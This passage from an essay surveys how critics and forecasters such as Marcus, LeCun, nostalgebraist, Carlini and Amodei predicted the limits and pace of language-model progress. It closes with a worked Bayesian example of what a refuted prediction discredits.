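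Marcus praised the model's fluency but found that it could not follow simple events. For two trophies on a table plus one more, it gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It correctly gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens, but when Marcus tried five less prominent places, it gave the right language only for the Spanish city of Figueres. The model scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark of his own.

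Marcus argued that predicting words is different from working out what has happened. To understand a story, a reader has to keep track of people and objects over time, and he thought GPT-2 could not do this. He concluded that the approach had failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in others. A month later, Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, proposed a hybrid system built on explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world, rather than on ever more data and computing power.

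Later models fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander describes a cycle in which a critic names a task that supposedly requires true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and critics find a slightly harder one. Marcus replied, in a passage Alexander quotes in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

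He had a point, since a correct answer about trophies does not show how the model counted them. But in 2020 he had used wrong answers as evidence that GPT-2 could not keep track of things. Wrong answers are weak evidence for that explanation if right answers do not count against it. He had inferred the mechanism from the model's behaviour, without looking inside it. Othello-GPT later showed that a network trained to predict tokens can keep track of a changing situation, so his explanation does not hold for every network trained this way.

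### LeCun's pushed table

LeCun at first took the other side of this argument. When Marcus posted his number examples in 2019, LeCun dismissed them as a quirk of numbers, which GPT-2 had not been specially trained on.

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave an example of his own. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, because everyone already knows it, and so a model trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000".

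Within about a year, users were getting the right answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Most of its training text was older than the interview, so it had probably not learned the answer from people discussing LeCun's example. LeCun had based his claim more on the training data than on the mechanism, and he assumed that a model can learn only what some text states outright. But text can also imply facts, and anyone who reads enough stories about people bumping tables and spilling coffee could work out what happens to objects on tables.

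LeCun's wider argument was about understanding the physical world well enough to control a robot, and one correct answer does not show that a model has that understanding. His example was a poor choice for this argument because the model could be asked about it in words.

### nostalgebraist's disappointment

The blogger nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of texts written by language models, many by a bot he ran on Tumblr. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he argued that making models larger mostly "de-noises" abilities that small ones already have, so the larger models are more reliable but don't gain fundamentally new strengths.

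He accepted much of Branwen's case in *scaling hypothesis* and elsewhere, including that the loss would continue to fall and that a model which predicted text perfectly would have a large share of all human abilities. But he doubted that any affordable increase in size would make models noticeably smarter. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either the prompts had not brought out what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little.

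He also argued from the training objective. The loss is highest on the kinds of text a model predicts worst, so a larger model should use its extra capacity to improve on those first, and abilities would rise slowly and together. He predicted that GPT-4 would still write Harry Potter stories in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive, only less often. He expected larger models to get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but wrote that "little will come of it".

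In the comments he explained his doubts about reasoning. He thought his own thinking involved a "babbler", which produces a stream of plausible words, and a "critic", which rejects most of them. GPT-3 could not revise a word after writing it, so a bad start became part of the text it had to continue. He suspected that models relied heavily on compressed memories of many similar texts, and that this would look like reasoning for a long time before its limits showed.

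Nostalgebraist's views were already changing when he published the draft, which he had written in July 2021. In November he added notes that withdrew some of its claims. Early BIG-Bench results, for example, included tasks on which models suddenly improved at around 100 billion parameters. Another user, janus, pointed out that small gains at each step can turn failure into success on a task with many steps, and nostalgebraist replied that he had not thought of this.

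In late 2022 he wrote *gpt-4 prediction*, in which he no longer expected abilities to grow evenly. GPT-3 had become a skilled translator before it could do fairly simple arithmetic, and it still could not read Morse code. He considered predicting that GPT-4 would also fail at Morse code but decided against it, because he expected some larger model to succeed and had no basis for saying whether it would be GPT-4.

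He predicted instead that GPT-4 would not be very useful. He expected businesses to use it for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3 for at least a year after its release. His reason this time was that nobody knew how to get the best out of language models, and he thought that training them on human ratings only hid the problem.

He also proposed OpenAI's revenue as a test of his prediction. The company expected dramatic growth in 2023 and especially 2024, and he wrote that either its projection or his prediction would come true. His prediction failed that test. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI was projecting $1 billion in revenue for 2024, and Sherwood News reported in 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $6 billion in 2024.

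Revenue can't show whether his 2021 claim about reasoning was correct. He may well have been right that pretraining alone gave GPT-3 no good way to reject its own mistakes. But his forecast was about future language models, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to give models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero something like the critic he thought was missing.

### Carlini changes his mind

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he misjudged language models. He gave talks on them between about 2018 and 2021 and considered them fun toys with no practical use, an opinion he kept through GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

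He was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next token would not make it build an internal model of the world. Without one, he reasoned, it could only be a simple statistical predictor, unable to stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. By 2025 he found language models extremely useful in his own work, and he wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind."

Carlini now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific thing that models will never do. He offers four candidates and notes that models had already partly crossed three of them:

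- **Learning from very little data.** OpenAI's o3 had solved puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great expense.
- **Doing better than the training data.** Models trained on chess games between weak players had learned to play better than any of those players.
- **Thinking more than a fixed number of steps ahead.** A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers.
- **Producing new knowledge.** Carlini thought this might be the last barrier, but he found it hard to define, because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems.

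He also recalls people saying in the second half of 2024 that language models had reached a plateau and would not get much better than GPT-4. OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1 then did much better on mathematics and programming. Their improvement came from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, calls the new major stage of training that year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, scored only slightly higher than GPT-4 on most benchmarks, which suggests that pretraining alone was bringing smaller gains. A forecast limited to pretraining might therefore have held up, but many people had predicted a plateau for language models in general.

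### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Predictions of human-level machines are much older than language models. Carlini quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in the 1970s that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

In 2020 a blogger predicted on Facebook that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most mental work, was only one to three years away. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) explains why. Whenever someone claimed that GPT-3 could not do something, someone else seemed to find a prompt that worked, and Branwen's remark that testing can prove only the presence of an ability "seemed solid". The remark is correct, but it doesn't support the prediction, because being unable to prove that an ability is absent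 is not evidence that it is present. Marcus had concluded too much from failed prompts, and the blogger made a similar mistake when people found better ones.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline passed in September 2025. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This suggests that even a company with strong reasons to use the technology fell behind his forecast, and most employers were presumably further behind. But anyone who had expected little change would have been much further from the truth than Amodei.

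*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate AI research and then improve very quickly. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the numerical measures had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen about three years after it. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

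Amodei's forecast and *AI 2027* both extrapolated from recent progress, not from an account of what goes on inside a model. *AI 2027* also assumed that better AI would speed up AI research.

### How experts and forecasters did

Professional forecasters have usually underestimated models' benchmark scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had skilled forecasters predict the best scores as of June 2022. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, scored 50%. On MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, the best model reached 68%, which the forecasters had also considered very unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did.

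The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern when it checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Participants had estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put it at 8.6% on average, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

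These errors are consistent with the failed predictions of AGI. A benchmark is a fixed target that developers can work towards, and they often reach it sooner than outsiders expect. AGI requires a system to do many things that no benchmark covers, and businesses need time to change how they work even when a model is ready. The same person could therefore underestimate next year's test scores and still overestimate how much AI will change the economy that year.

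Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on the definition. In 2020, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" to be decades away. By July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters put it at October 2032, and the site's forecast for "weakly general AI", which a system can meet by passing a short list of tests, was August 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a far more demanding definition, under which a system has to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. When it surveyed its own panels in the spring of 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

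Opinions can also swing within months. In January 2026, Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, described how OpenAI's first reasoning models had convinced many people in early 2025 that AGI was close. He said that in the second half of that year, the same people came to expect AGI later than they had before those models appeared. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had far outscored OpenAI's earlier models on ARC-AGI-3.

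*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* shows a more useful way to revise a forecast. Its author had earlier given a 75% probability that language models would keep improving, as they grew, on ARC and on a planning task with stacked blocks. The follow-up printed that figure beside the new one, which was 100% because the improvement had happened, so readers could see how much the author's view had changed and why. It also concluded that language models would probably scale straight to AGI, which is a much larger claim than the one the evidence had confirmed.

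### Where the disagreement stands

LeCun has since left Meta and still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He instead favours "world models" that learn about three-dimensional space from physical data (Landymore, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*). Marcus also holds to his earlier view, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

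Landymore also reports an argument by Benjamin Riley, who runs a venture called Cognitive Resonance. Brain scans show that people use different regions for language and for mathematics, and many people who lose their language can still solve problems. Riley infers that a better model of language will not become a thinking machine. The evidence shows that people can think without language, but not what a network can learn from text that people wrote while thinking. The modular-addition networks learned to calculate without anything resembling a human brain.

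The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more careful case in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She accepts that current models do impressive work but worries that their abilities are so uneven. A person who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones, but a model may solve an advanced mathematics problem and then fail an elementary one. She attributes this to how models learn. People explore the world, have bodies and care about the results of what they do, while a model learns mainly by predicting text.

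Mitchell's observations are better supported than her explanation. Researchers have repeatedly measured the unevenness, but nobody has shown that the lack of a body causes it. Narrow training data or poorly chosen tests might also cause it. One of her examples is a network that learned to call skin lesions malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors measure malignant lesions more often. Better training photographs would have fixed this error, even though the network would still have had no body.

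She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. In 2019 he said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding, a claim Marcus then attacked. The criticism is hard to dismiss as prejudice when someone so committed to the method shares it.

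Others argue about the speed of progress. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. His main reason is cost. Developers could multiply the computing power they used for reinforcement learning many times over while it was a small part of the total, but doing so again is expensive once it is a large part.

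In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expects slow progress in the near term and explosive progress later. He points out that companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If the companies were close to a machine that learned as people do, he argues, they wouldn't need to build in each skill beforehand. This is good evidence about what models could not yet learn by themselves in 2025, though a company might also buy such training because it is quicker.

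The case for acceleration is that AI has started to do AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that such self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If the estimate is roughly right, progress may be faster than the old trend predicts. The estimate still would not show that each improvement makes the next one easier, which a lasting acceleration requires.

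Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* allows that advances could peter out or that a breakthrough could lift progress above the trend. It counts perhaps two such breakthroughs in the past 20 years, deep learning at scale and, less certainly, large-scale pretraining. It does not count reasoning models, although they probably made 2025 an above-trend year. One or two cases are too few to say much about when the next breakthrough will come.

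The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, treats several paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because of shortages of data or energy. It could also continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

### Which weaknesses remain

Some of the weaknesses that sceptics named still appear in recent tests, and models have largely overcome others:

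| Weakness | Named by | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving wrong answers with confidence | Mitchell | Still common. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 40.2% of the answers that expressed no doubt were wrong. |
| Losing track of a changing situation | Marcus | Still present in some models. He and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-32B, even with full reasoning, solved only 29% of puzzles with eight rearrangements. |
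| Failing when a problem contains irrelevant details | Mitchell | Every model in a set of tests by Apple researchers did substantially worse. She dates the finding to 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026. |
| Failing to learn an unfamiliar task from little experience | Mitchell, Carlini | Much reduced on one kind of task. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. |

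Qwen3-32B, the model in the second row, is an open model from 2025, and the leading models of 2026 are much stronger. Its failures show that the weakness persisted for several years after GPT-2, but not that every current model has it. Mitchell's remaining points, that models have no bodies and no desires of their own, describe how models differ from people. They become claims about ability only when someone names a task that requires a body or desires.

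### What a refuted prediction discredits

When a model does something that a sceptic said it could not do, the result counts heavily against the sceptic's reason and much less against the idea that some limit exists. A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that someone starts with these beliefs about whether current methods will stall short of human-level ability:

| Belief | Before | Chance of a pass if the belief is true | After the pass |
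|---|---|---|---|
| They will stall, for the reason the sceptic gave | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| They will stall, for some other reason | 30% | 60% | 51% |
| They will not stall | 20% | 60% | 34% |

Each figure in the last column comes from Bayes' rule. Multiply the first two numbers in the row, then divide by the total for all three rows:

0.50 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.35

After the model passes the test, belief in the sceptic's reason falls from 50% to 14%. Belief that the methods will stall for any reason falls only from 80% to 66%, because someone who expected a different limit had no particular reason to expect the model to fail this test.

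Carlini has given up his old argument from next-token prediction, but he still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of progress, and admits that he has "no earthly idea" what. He draws a comparison with NASA, whose share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in its first three years and fourfold in the next four. By the end of the 1960s, people had walked on the moon, and anyone extending that trend would have expected a lunar base. Spending then fell by half within about five years and never recovered, although nothing in physics required the cut.

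Repeated failed predictions of this kind weaken the general case for a nearby limit, especially when several people give similar reasons. Marcus in 2020 and Carlini in 2021 both argued that training on prediction could not produce a model of the world, and both expected particular failures that did not last. Anyone who makes the same argument today needs new evidence for it. Ord's argument is about cost, so the trophy and pushed-table examples have no bearing on it.

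The same reasoning applies to missed deadlines. Minsky's forecast was wrong by decades, which discredits his reasons for thinking three to eight years would be enough. Language models can now read Shakespeare and tell a joke, so the missed deadline didn't show that machines would never do either.
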